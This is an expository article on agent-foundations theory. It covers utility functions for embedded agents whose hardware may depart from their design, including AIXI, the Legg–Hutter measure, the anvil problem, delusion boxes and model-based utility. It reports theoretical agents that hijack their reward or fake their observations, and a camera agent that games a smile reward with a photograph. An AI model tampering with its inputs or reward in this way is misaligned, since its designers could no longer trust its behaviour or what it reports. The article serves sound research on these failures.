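# Utility functions for embedded agents that are imperfect realisations of their design

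## The design, the machine and the utility function

In the theory of rational agents, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that rank high on some scale. Most of the theory treats the agent as an abstract program, which never overheats, runs out of memory or misreads a number. But a designer ends up with a physical machine, the *physical realisation*, that carries out the program, the *intended design*, more or less faithfully. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way that things can go. The designer specifies the agent in an ideal setting, but all of the agent's consequences occur in the physical one. The difficulty is to define a utility function that scores a design by what its realisations bring about, including the faulty ones. The subject belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that studies idealised agents mathematically.

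A grower wants the air in a greenhouse to stay at 20 °C all winter. An engineer writes a program that reads the thermometer once a minute, compares the reading with the target, and switches the heater on if the reading is lower and off otherwise. That program is the intended design. The realisation is a cheap chip that holds the target in an eight-bit register as 00010100, binary for 20. Every so often a stray particle or a dip in the voltage flips one of these bits, though the program stays the same. If the bit worth 16 flips, the register holds 4, and the heater stays off until the greenhouse is close to freezing. If the bit worth 32 flips, the register holds 52, and the heater never stops.

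Suppose the engineer writes a second program, which stores the target in three registers and uses whatever value at least two of them share. On a machine that makes no errors, the two programs give the same heater command for every possible series of readings. On the real chip, they can behave differently. Suppose each register has a 1 in 100 chance of a flip over the winter, the flips are independent, a wrong target kills the plants, and the voting step never fails (a generous assumption, since the same chip does the voting). The one-register program then loses the plants in 1 winter in 100, and the three-register program in about 3 winters in 10,000. Under a theory that considers only an agent's input–output behaviour, the two designs are equally good.

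### Policies, histories and expected utility

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action $a$, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. The sequence of these exchanges is the *history*. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Formally, the agent is its policy. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that takes the history and returns a probability for each possible next percept. In the greenhouse, the observations are thermometer readings and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off".

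A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each complete history $h$. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each history is under that policy:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

Here $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability that $h$ occurs if the agent follows $\pi$. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$. Legg and Hutter write the expected value of that sum as $V^\pi_\mu$, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

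The word "history" can mean two different things here. An interaction history contains only what passes between agent and environment, which in the greenhouse means readings and heater commands. A world history contains everything that happens, including the state of the plants and the contents of the register. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that designers care about what happens in the world, so that an evaluation has to look at world histories. The phrase "if the agent follows $\pi$" also hides an assumption, because a machine built to follow $\pi$ may not do so. A score for a design $D$ that allowed for both points would look something like this:

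$$\text{Score}(D) = \sum_w P(w \mid D)\, u(w)$$

where $w$ is a world history and $P(w \mid D)$ is the probability that $w$ comes about when somebody builds $D$ out of the hardware available. Writing this down is easy. Almost all of the difficulty sits in $P(w \mid D)$, which calls for a theory of how machines depart from their designs, and in $u(w)$, which has to find things like "the greenhouse" in a description of the physical world.

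### The Solomonoff prior, AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

An agent that does not know its environment needs a probability distribution over the environments it might face. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s. He treated each hypothesis as a program for a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) and gave a program of $L$ bits a weight of about $2^{-L}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. This is one way to make Occam's razor exact. Observations then eliminate every program whose output does not match them, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

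The scheme is an extremely strong predictor. Soares cites Solomonoff's 1978 proof that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the data. However, no computer can calculate the scheme's own distribution exactly.

A related quantity, the *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while almost no random string of that length has a program much shorter than itself. Swapping one universal machine for another changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

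AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins this prior to the maximisation of reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, $q$ is a program that acts as the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step $k$ to a final step $m$, the horizon. At each future step, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and select the best action in response.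 AIXI performs the first action of the best plan.

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a score for arbitrary agents:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value defined above. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, with simple ones counting for more. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others. AIXI gets the highest score possible, which is to be expected because Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to mirror AIXI's equations.

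$\Upsilon$ takes only the policy $\pi$ as input. The engineer's two greenhouse programs compute the same policy, so they have the same $\Upsilon$, even though one loses the plants more than thirty times as often as the other when run on the chip.

### Cartesian and embedded agents

AIXI is a *Cartesian* agent, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the usual definition of such an agent as a system separate from its environment, with only sensory information and motor outputs crossing the boundary between them. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, depicts this as two Turing machines, each with an input tape, a work tape and an output tape. Whatever one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. The environment therefore cannot write to the agent's work tape or edit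 its program, which are the places where a flipped bit does its damage.

The AIXI formula has the same structure. The environment enters it only through the symbols $o$ and $r$. Another "max" determines each later action, up to $a_m$, so the formula assumes that the same calculation will run undisturbed at every future step. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) similarly describes the original AIXI as an agent with a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

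Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an *embedded* agent, living inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these four features overlap heavily.

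It is tempting to put AIXI's trouble down to its being uncomputable. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable in a suitable sense and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis contains AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that an environment with a second AIXI in it falls outside the class for the same reason. But cutting AIXI down to a computable size does not help much. Soares considers an agent that looks only at programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. To do so, the agent must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. The agent therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. Bensinger drew the moral in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014): the fault lies in the Cartesian assumption and would survive a solution to the computing problem. (Later work proves some results about versions of AIXI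 that do predict their own actions.)

### The anvil problem

The best-known illustration is the anvil problem, which Bensinger says Eliezer Yudkowsky named. In *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014), Bensinger imagines AIXI running on an impossibly powerful computer and receiving rewards for scientific exploration. After a run of successes, it is allowed to design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on the computer to see what happens. On Bensinger's account, all of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that go on producing percepts. It can consider which percepts might follow the blow, but not the possibility that there will be none and that nothing will be left to compute its next action. An agent with no hypothesis on which its own computing stops has no reason to protect its hardware. It may still avoid anvils if its programmers have arranged for low rewards near them, but this requires the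 programmers to anticipate the danger.

Bensinger argues that adding programs that halt would not help, because the instruction to halt takes extra bits and no past experience of halting can ever offset them. The shortest program that fits the data so far will therefore be one that carries on.

This account needs some correction. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the class of environments in AIXI's prior already includes some that may stop returning percepts. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1, and they propose to read the shortfall as the probability of death:

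$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h a)$$

Here $\nu$ is a model of the environment, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the next action, and $e$ ranges over the possible percepts. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly as it would treat an inescapable state whose reward is always 0, so AIXI does have a kind of representation of death.

With this representation, however, whether AIXI avoids death depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death counts as 0, the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death as long as some other action has positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death still counts as 0, which is now the best outcome, and the same agent seeks it out. Such a shift would change nothing with ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1.

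Learning doesn't repair this. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives more weight to a version of the environment in which there was no risk, because the only evidence that the risk was real would be its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, however dangerous, the estimated probability of death along the path AIXI takes falls to zero. The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI never tries, such as jumping off a cliff.

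In the greenhouse example, the model's definition of death also fails to cover a bit flip in the register. Death in this model means that percepts stop arriving, but after the flip the thermometer readings keep arriving and the chip keeps responding to them under a different policy.

V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, disputed that the anvil revealed anything special about Cartesian agents and argued that it conflates two problems. The first is how to learn by trial and error when a single error can be permanent. Reinforcement learning researchers already knew about this problem, and V_V thought it had no general solution. The second is how to choose well when actions can modify the agent. V_V considered this easier, since a Cartesian agent can represent "this destroys me" as "this leaves the world in a state where I can no longer get reward". Bensinger granted that such indirect representations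 are possible but doubted that anyone could supply them for every case, because the agent needs to know anything useful about the physical conditions of its own computing, not only what would destroy it. The greenhouse example supports Bensinger on this point, because the chip has the wrong target but can still act, and it continues to work competently towards 4 °C.

Being physical can cause problems even for a machine without faults. In the Heating Up game, which Soares describes, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or do a very long computation to crack the box open, for a reward of 10. A thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The result therefore depends on how much heat the agent's computation gives off, which is not an action the agent sends through any output channel. Soares concludes that no pairing of agent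 and environment in the Legg–Hutter framework captures the game.

Scoring an embedded agent also requires working out what would have happened if it had acted differently, even though its program and surroundings already determine what it does. This requires a decision theory. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an action by the utility one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it, and *causal decision theory* ranks it by what taking it would cause. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, values a choice by what would follow, across all possible worlds, if the decision algorithm produced it. An agent that cannot work out every consequence of its own program also faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had the resources to compute. Demski and Garrabrant show that evidential decision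 theory can fail when an agent is certain that it will not take an action, because calculating that action's expected utility then involves dividing zero by zero.

### Three ways to lose the plants

When the grower finds dead plants in February, the cause may be any of three quite different failures.

The utility function may rank outcomes wrongly. Suppose the grower wants healthy tomatoes, but the engineer's function counts the minutes that the air spends at 20 °C. A capable controller might seal every vent to hold the heat in and get a perfect score while mould spreads over the leaves. This is *reward misspecification*, and it does its harm even when the chip works flawlessly. Soares gives particular attention to the case where designers state the goal in terms of what the agent observes. His example is an agent with a camera that earns reward for smiling faces and so props a photograph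 of smiling people in front of the lens. A greenhouse controller with the same defect would warm the thermometer and leave the air cold. (The "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, is this defect in its purest form.)

The designer may also have written the utility function in terms that do not match the real world. The engineer's function refers to a single "temperature of the greenhouse", whereas a detailed physical description would give the speeds of many different molecules, in air that might be 26 °C under the roof and 14 °C among the roots. The grower and the engineer could agree completely about what they want and still have no rule for working out from that description whether they have it. The set of objects and states in which someone writes a model or a goal is its *ontology*, and Soares calls the problem of connecting the goal's ontology to the model's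 ontology identification. He shows that the problem remains hard even for a goal as precise as making diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A Turing machine used as a world model has no part labelled "carbon atom", and in a quantum-mechanical model the correspondence with atoms may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

The remaining possibility is that the machine does not carry out the design. The utility function ranks outcomes as the grower would and everyone agrees on where to hang the thermometer, but the register holds 4, which is not what the design specifies. Bensinger compares the relation between a physical computer and an abstract one to that between heaps of apples and numbers. Two apples and three apples generally make five apples, but not if someone cuts them up. Similarly, a chip can behave like the program for months without being the program,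 and improving the utility function will not stop the chip's bits from flipping.

These failures can be impossible to tell apart from the outside. A chip whose register has changed from 20 to 4 issues the same commands as a sound chip whose engineer typed 4 by mistake. The two cases differ in their design, which is not an object in the greenhouse. A utility function that scores designs by their flawed realisations therefore needs both a ranking of outcomes and an account of which physical systems count as realisations of which design, how often they go wrong, and in what ways.

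## Utility computed from observations or from a learned model

The early proposals focused on how to rank outcomes, and in particular on what the utility function should take as input. An agent has no direct access to the state of the world, only a record of its actions and observations and whatever model it has built from them. The simplest option is to compute utility from the observations.

Write $u^*$ for the utility function the designer wants, defined on world histories, and $\hat u$ for the one the designer gives the agent. Reward misspecification does damage when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

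$$EU_{\hat u}(\pi) > EU_{\hat u}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad EU_{u^*}(\pi) < EU_{u^*}(\pi')$$

An agent that maximises $\hat u$ will then prefer $\pi$, the policy its designer likes less. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore and reward it for moving forward without hitting anything. It soon finds that driving in circles is optimal.

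If $\hat u$ depends only on observations, it must also give the same number to any two world histories that produce the same observations, however much their values under $u^*$ differ. An agent that can influence its sensors can exploit this, as the greenhouse controller does if it warms only the thermometer.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model this with a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent that can rewrite observations. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The environment receives $a^e_t$ and returns an observation $o^e_t$. The box runs the program $d_t$ on that observation, and the agent sees only the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. A greenhouse controller with such a box could send it the program "output 20" and leave the heater off.

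The agents that Ring and Orseau compare all work like AIXI. Each has a prior $\rho$ over environments and chooses the action with the highest expected weighted sum of future utilities. The weight $w(t,k)$ is how much the utility at step $k$ matters at step $t$. The agents differ only in their utility functions and weights.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Weight $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to $m$ steps ahead, then 0 |
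| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$, so sooner is better |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | As for the reward-seeking agent |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

Here $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all environments consistent with the history $h$. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make it small by ruling out as many environments as it can.

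The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

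$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is two thirds if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. As long as honest work brings less than the maximum reward, an agent with enough confidence in the box will choose the box.

The goal-seeking agent's choice depends on how quickly each route satisfies its goal. Suppose 2 faked observations would satisfy the goal, while reaching it without the box takes 5 actions. The box is worth at least $p/4$ and the honest route at most $1/32$, so the agent uses the box if $p$ exceeds 1/8. Almost any goal that takes longer to achieve than to fake gives a similarly low threshold.

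The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations predictable. It makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ errors before it learns an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$, so it makes more errors when that weight is small. The class of all environments that contain a box has more weight than any one member of it. The agent therefore becomes convinced that it has a box before it learns the rest of its environment, and from then on it can feed itself a sequence it already knows.

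Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason not to use the box. Observations it writes for itself are consistent with every environment that contains a box, so they can never bring $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of those environments. Observations from outside can bring it down further, towards the weight of the true environment alone.

Ring and Orseau reasonably call these results "statements" with "arguments". The result about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also assume that the agent has explored enough for $p$ to become as high as the argument needs. This assumption may not hold for AIXI, which, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), does not explore enough and generally learns the value only of the actions it takes. If AIXI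 never tried the box, it might never learn the box's value. Later work has often dropped the qualification. For example, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

The reward-seeking agent needs the box to overwrite only its reward, so it can keep watching the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations and can no longer see the world. This matters once something in the world can harm them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simple case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0. A reward-seeking agent with the box set to 1 can then lose reward only by becoming the simpleton, so its utility matches that of a *survival agent*, which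 gets 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that an artificial agent should compute utility from a model built from its observations, not directly from the observations. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness he cares about. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, infers from the silence that they are resting, and judges from this mental model that they are reasonably happy. He can also watch a film without coming to believe that its events are happening in his house.

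The agent begins by finding the most probable model of its environment, given its history:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Each $q$ is a program that can include random choices, $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it would produce the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$, and $\rho(q)$ favours short programs. Call the winner $q_0$. Its internal states stand for the parts of the world that the agent may not be able to see. The agent then computes utility from those states:

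$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The formula averages over everything that might have been going on behind the observations, weighted by how likely the model makes it. Since the agent has no model at first, it follows a training utility function that rewards learning until some step $M$, and only then switches to its real one.

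In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has a bit $s$ and two more bits that act as a clock. Every fourth step, $s$ takes a random value, which it keeps for the next three steps. The agent's action has three bits: a guess $a$, a switch $b$ that turns the delusion box on, and a bit $c$ for the box to display. The agent observes a single bit $o$, which equals $s$ when the box is off and $c$ when it is on. The designer, who does not know what the learned model will look like, writes the utility function in words. The utility is 1 when the agent's previous guess equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

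During training the agent sometimes turns the box on for a step or two. When it turns the box off, $o$ returns to its earlier value. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so an accurate model needs a separate variable, $s$, for it. The designer's phrase can now refer to $s$, and the utility at step $t$ becomes 1 if $a_{t-1} = s_t$ and 0 otherwise.

With the box off, the agent can predict $s$ on three steps out of four and must guess at random on the other, so its average utility is $\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875$. With the box permanently on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it has good reason not to keep the box on. If the designer had defined utility on the observation $o$, the agent could have scored a perfect 1 while seeing nothing, by setting $c$ equal to its last guess at every step.

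However, the protection is weaker than the averages suggest. The agent needs to look only on the step when $s$ changes, and it loses nothing by using the box on the other three steps. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model puts no further value on observing. His other example avoids this by giving the world a 1% chance at every step of departing from its usual pattern, so that each observation gives the agent some new information. He proves that an agent with the right model will not use the box in this example. He argues, but does not prove, that the agent will learn the right model. His short Java program tested 1,458 candidate sets of deterministic rules, and only the true rules and a version of them with two terms swapped fitted the data. But a run of coincidences in the data could still lead the agent to a different model.

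Hibbard says the method needs prior knowledge of the environment. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer to a ready-made model. If the designer knows nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. Designers know the physical world only in part, so they supply specifications, such as a description and photographs of John Smith for a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must match the specification to a structure in its learned model. If it finds no match or several, it fails or keeps learning, which may produce a better match. Hibbard accepts that the approach will not work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world.

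He leaves out how the matching would work and assumes that suitable algorithms exist. This is a lot to assume, because the matching is a case of ontology identification, which is hard even for a goal as precise as making diamond. (A model that changes its ontology as it learns makes this harder again.)

### Utility over histories or over programs

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of 2012, a contributor called Anja replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. In his reply, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen objected that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. It could penalise actions that look like tampering with the sensors, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties.

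Mennen proposed a different input. In AIXI's framework, the program $q$ that the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including things the agent never observes. He therefore defined utility on the pair and moved it inside AIXI's sum over programs:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\;\sum_{q:\;q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1\ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

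Two programs can now send the agent identical observations and have different utilities. One might contain a warm greenhouse and the other a frozen greenhouse with a warm thermometer.

It may be surprising, then, that the two kinds of utility function have the same expressive power. A utility over histories becomes a utility over programs if one gives every program the same function. For the opposite direction, Anja and Mennen arrived at the following formula in the comments, after some correction of each other's factors:

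$$u(h) = \frac{1}{\xi(h)} \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\; u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)$$

Here $\xi(h)$ is the total weight of the programs consistent with $h$, so $u(h)$ is the average utility of the worlds the agent might be in. Suppose only two programs fit a winter of 20 °C readings. One is 100 bits long and describes a world where the air is warm, which has a utility of 1. The other is 102 bits long and describes a world where only the thermometer is warm, which has a utility of 0. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the history has a utility of 0.8. An agent that maximises this function over histories takes the same actions as one that uses the original function over programs.

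The equivalence means that the agents make the same choices, not that their utility functions are equally easy to write down. The formula divides by $\xi(h)$, which no computer can calculate exactly. Even if a computer can approximate the utilities over programs from below, without ever overshooting, its approximations of the converted function may converge only by moving both up and down. For this reason Anja tentatively favoured utilities over programs. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that a utility defined on a sensory channel is either wrong or "a utility function with a second induction system hidden inside it". The formula for $u(h)$ fits the second description because it weighs all the programs that could have produced the data.

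Anja went on to argue that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not choose to build a delusion box. Suppose an action builds the box in some environments and does something else in others, and the designers have identified every environment where it builds the box and given the action no credit there. The agent will then take the action only if its results in the other environments, where it does not build the box, make it worthwhile.

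The argument is sound, but it assumes most of what a designer would want to know. Anja made much the same point to Mennen, that his proposal stops the agent from deluding itself only if someone can specify which combinations of program and action contain a delusion box. Mennen thought this fairly straightforward, since AIXI already considers both the honest program and the one that mimics it. He is right that the agent keeps the two hypotheses apart, but the designer still has to write a function that takes an arbitrary program and determines whether it contains living tomatoes.

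### Models chosen for their predictions

A commenter on the exchange raised an objection that would remain even if someone wrote that function. Mennen's proposal works if AIXI's assumptions hold literally, so that the agent runs on an impossibly powerful computer and an ordinary computer could run the world. One of the agent's hypotheses then describes the world exactly, and the utility function can evaluate the world's true state. But a real environment is at least as complex as the agent inside it, so none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true and it must evaluate utility on approximations. The agent selects these because they predict its observations well, which doesn't ensure that they are accurate about whatever the utility depends on.

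In the greenhouse, a model can have one kind of accuracy without the other. A model that treats the air as having a single temperature could predict a thermometer at head height almost perfectly. But it contains no separate temperature for the air among the roots, which may be 14 °C and which the tomatoes depend on. More readings from that thermometer would not expose the omission. One could require models that make similar predictions to have similar utilities, but the commenter regarded this as the unsolved part of the problem.

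The objection also applies to Hibbard's proposal, because $\lambda(h)$ selects a model by its simplicity and its fit to the history, without considering utility. It doesn't affect his examples, because the bit that matters for utility also influences what the agent observes. In the example with the 1% disturbances, the "hidden" bit is a copy of an observable bit's value one step earlier, so a model that got it wrong would soon make wrong predictions. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that has little effect on the observations, though the objection doesn't show that an agent with an approximate model must go wrong.

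### AIXI with a general utility function

The forum posts also left some mathematics unfinished. As Martin and colleagues had pointed out, AIXI's prior includes environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, and it is not obvious what "expected utility" means for these environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a rigorous definition in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using a utility function that assigns a non-negative number to every interaction history, including those that stop after finitely many steps.

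Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They show that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. Without continuity, there may be none. Mennen had found this problem with an agent that can either wait or stop. Stopping at step $n$ has a utility of $1 - 1/n$, and waiting forever has a utility of 0. Stopping one step later is always better, so the agent never stops and gets a utility of 0.

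Wyeth and Hutter say the missing probability can mean two things. It may be the chance that the interaction ends, as Martin and colleagues assumed, in which case the designer has to say how good each finished history is. Or it may represent ignorance, because the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. For this second reading, they use the *Choquet integral*, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility over all the ways of assigning the missing probability.

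The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", the agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Each time the agent picks 2, there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Always picking 1 has value 1. If an ended interaction brings no more reward, always picking 2 has value $2/3$, so always picking 1 is the better of these two policies. On the ignorance reading, an ended interaction counts as its worst possible continuation, which still gives 1 per step because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always picking 2 then has value $4/3$ and is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings give the same value when 0 is among the possible rewards and none is negative.

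They do not claim to have settled which reading is right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they grant that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The Choquet version has the technical advantage that if a computer can approximate a continuous utility function from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not true in general when the designer assigns utilities to finished histories directly.

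Wyeth and Hutter's presentation of their class of utility functions as covering the earlier suggestions, including Mennen's, needs qualification. Their functions take an interaction history as input, so a utility over programs must first go through the conversion formula, which can destroy continuity. For example, a utility might be 1 for one program that outputs zeros forever and 0 for every other program. The converted function is then positive on an endless string of zeros but 0 on a string whose first nonzero symbol is the billionth.

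### The assumption of faultless execution

All of these proposals assume that something computes the agent's formula correctly at every step. Ring and Orseau come closest to dropping this assumption, since they let the environment overwrite the agent's code, but an infinitely fast oracle outside the environment executes that code perfectly. Hibbard states that his framework does not include the agent's physical implementation. He proves that his agent will not choose to change its own utility function if the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, but a stray particle in a memory chip breaks that condition. He also notes that a real agent may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting its implementation.

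Mennen's formula does not remove the problem of self-modelling. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* expected the problem to vanish if the utility function took a world model as input, because the agent could then find itself in the model. But the program $q$ takes the agent's actions as given, and nothing inside $q$ produces them. If $q$ contains a chip that looks like the agent, damage to that chip changes what happens in $q$ but not which actions the formula feeds in. Wyeth and Hutter's version allows a history to end early, but it also does not model a machine that carries on with the wrong program.

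In a comment under his post, Mennen considered an agent that might not carry out its own plan. He changed the waiting example so that waiting for ever has a utility of 1, and added a third action that lowers utility by 1,000 if the agent takes it before stopping. An agent that trusts itself completely should wait for ever. If it has a small chance of taking the third action by accident at every step, it should eventually stop, because the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero while the risk at each step remains. With a chance of one in a billion per step, it should stop after about 1,000 steps. Mennen assumed the chance of error. For the greenhouse controller, it would have to be derived from a description of the chip, and it would have to be lower for the three-register program than for the one-register program.

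## Agents run by the world, with partial trust in their hardware

If the environment ran the agent's program, the chance of error would follow from how the environment works. Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed a measure for such agents in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a year after their paper on the delusion box. Their agent is a program of limited length that somebody places in the environment. The environment then runs the program and can also alter or destroy it.

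### From the Legg–Hutter measure to an agent the world computes

Orseau and Ring start from the Legg–Hutter score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ and write it one step at a time:

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid h a)\,\big[\,r + V(\pi, h a o)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $\xi$ is the mixture of all the environments, weighted by simplicity. The value of a history is the reward expected at the next step plus the value of the longer history that results. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of the empty history.

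This equation keeps the agent outside the world in two ways. The same $\pi$ appears on both sides, so nothing can change the policy, and $\pi$ outputs an action at once however long its calculation would take. To limit the calculation, Orseau and Ring use *bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell defined in 1995. Russell fixes a computer and compares only the programs it can run. The computer runs a program for a set time at each step, say 0.01 seconds, and outputs a default action if the program has none ready. Orseau and Ring combine this with $\Upsilon$ and let the policy rewrite itself by choosing its successor. They also replace reward with a utility function $u$ between 0 and 1, and weight step $k$ by a number $\gamma_k$, where the weights add up to 1.

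Next they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The policy $\pi_k$ now only proposes a successor, $\pi'_k$. The environment returns the actual successor, $\pi_{k+1}$, which may be different:

$$V(\pi_k, h) = \sum_{\pi'_k} \pi_k(\pi'_k) \sum_{\pi_{k+1}} \rho(\pi_{k+1} \mid h\,\pi_k \pi'_k)\,\big[\gamma_k\, u(h\,\pi_k\pi'_k\pi_{k+1}) + V(\pi_{k+1}, h\,\pi_k\pi'_k)\big]$$

The history $h$ now consists of earlier policies and proposals, and $\rho$ is the probability distribution that describes the environment. There are no longer separate actions and observations, because the environment can read from and write to the agent's memory directly. In the greenhouse, the program might propose a chip state with 20 in the register, and a stray particle might change the 20 to 4.

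At this stage, an oracle outside the environment still calculates $\pi_k(\pi'_k)$ instantly and without error. The last step gives this job to the environment as well. The factor $\pi_k(\pi'_k)$ becomes one more probability under the environment's own dynamics, and the two sums merge into one. The final definition is shorter than the one they started from:

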